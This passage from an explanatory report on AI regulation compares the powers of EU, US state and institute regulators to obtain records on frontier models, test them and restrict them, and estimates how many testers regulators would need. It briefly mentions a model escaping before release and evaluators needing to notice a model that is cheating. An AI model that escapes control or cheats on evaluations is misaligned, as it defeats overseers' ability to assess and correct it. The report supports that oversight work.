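1. The exclusion ends when a developer puts an AI system into service, which can include supplying it for the developer's own use.
2. Staff normally use a model through a larger system that gives it tools and permissions.
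3. Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

On this reading, a company whose engineers use an unreleased model to write code may already have duties under Article 55. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97 also exempts some purely internal uses, and the Act requires a link to the EU. Pistillo concludes that the question is open. To use this argument against OpenAI or Anthropic, the Commission would need to show that staff were already using the model for ordinary work when it escaped.

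Even if Scannell is right, the exclusion doesn't stop regulators from requesting the records of pre-release tests once a developer releases the model. Article 92 expressly lets the AI Office ask about internal testing, and a developer can't show that it assessed a model's risks without those records. If a model escaped in July and the developer released it in September without fixing the cause, the Commission could challenge the September risk assessment, which would be a stronger case than one about the escape itself.

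### What US states and the testing institutes can do

| | European Commission | State attorneys general | UK AISI and the US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting documents | Can require them | Can use the reports the laws require, subpoenas and lawsuits | By agreement |
| Testing a model | Can order access | No express power in the three state laws | By agreement |
| Restricting a model | Can request restriction or withdrawal, with fines for refusal | Would need a court order | No power |
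| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million in California; up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | None |

A state attorney general is well equipped to prove that a company's statement was false. Subpoenaed emails could show that an engineer had warned of the missing filters, which no test of the model would reveal. Documents are much less useful if the company never looked for the danger. The attorney general would find one attempt per task in the records, but not the score of 41 that ten attempts would have produced.

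Once a state has sued, it can ask to inspect and test relevant evidence under the ordinary rules of civil procedure, and it could hire a laboratory to run the tests. The company would probably object that the model is a trade secret, and a judge would have to set the terms. The state could therefore test the model only after finding enough evidence to sue.

Federal officials have also begun by seeking documents. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over records on safety incidents.

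Before August 2026, the EU, like the institutes, depended on developers' agreement, and it spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The company agreed in June, The Next Web reports. By then, a Commission spokesperson had warned that the AI Office would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Voluntary testing has an advantage over an order because a developer may tell a friendly institute about weaknesses it hasn't fixed, whereas its lawyers will check every answer if it faces a fine. The AI Office could keep some of this openness by starting with structured dialogue and ordering access only if the answers are poor.

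### Do regulators have enough testers?

Legal powers are of little use without staff who can build a scaffold or notice that a model is cheating. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff that year. None of the state offices that receive developers' reports or enforce the state laws has traditionally tested AI models.

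If the AI Office tested one model a year from each of 30 companies, and each test took four people six weeks, the tests would take 720 weeks of work a year. That would require about 16 full-time testers, each working 45 weeks a year. If each of the Code's four main risks needed its own team, the office would need 64 testers. Testing only the five most capable models for all four risks would require about 11.

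Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The scientific panel has 60 members, according to Dunya News, but they have other jobs at universities and institutions. In a consultation response, Uuk urged the Commission to fund training and independent evaluators. While so few people can do the work, this would help more than tighter conflict-of-interest rules.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. In November, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results and the amount of computation used in training. Checking the computation would be an easy place to start,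 because an official can compare a developer's figure with its hardware records without running the model.
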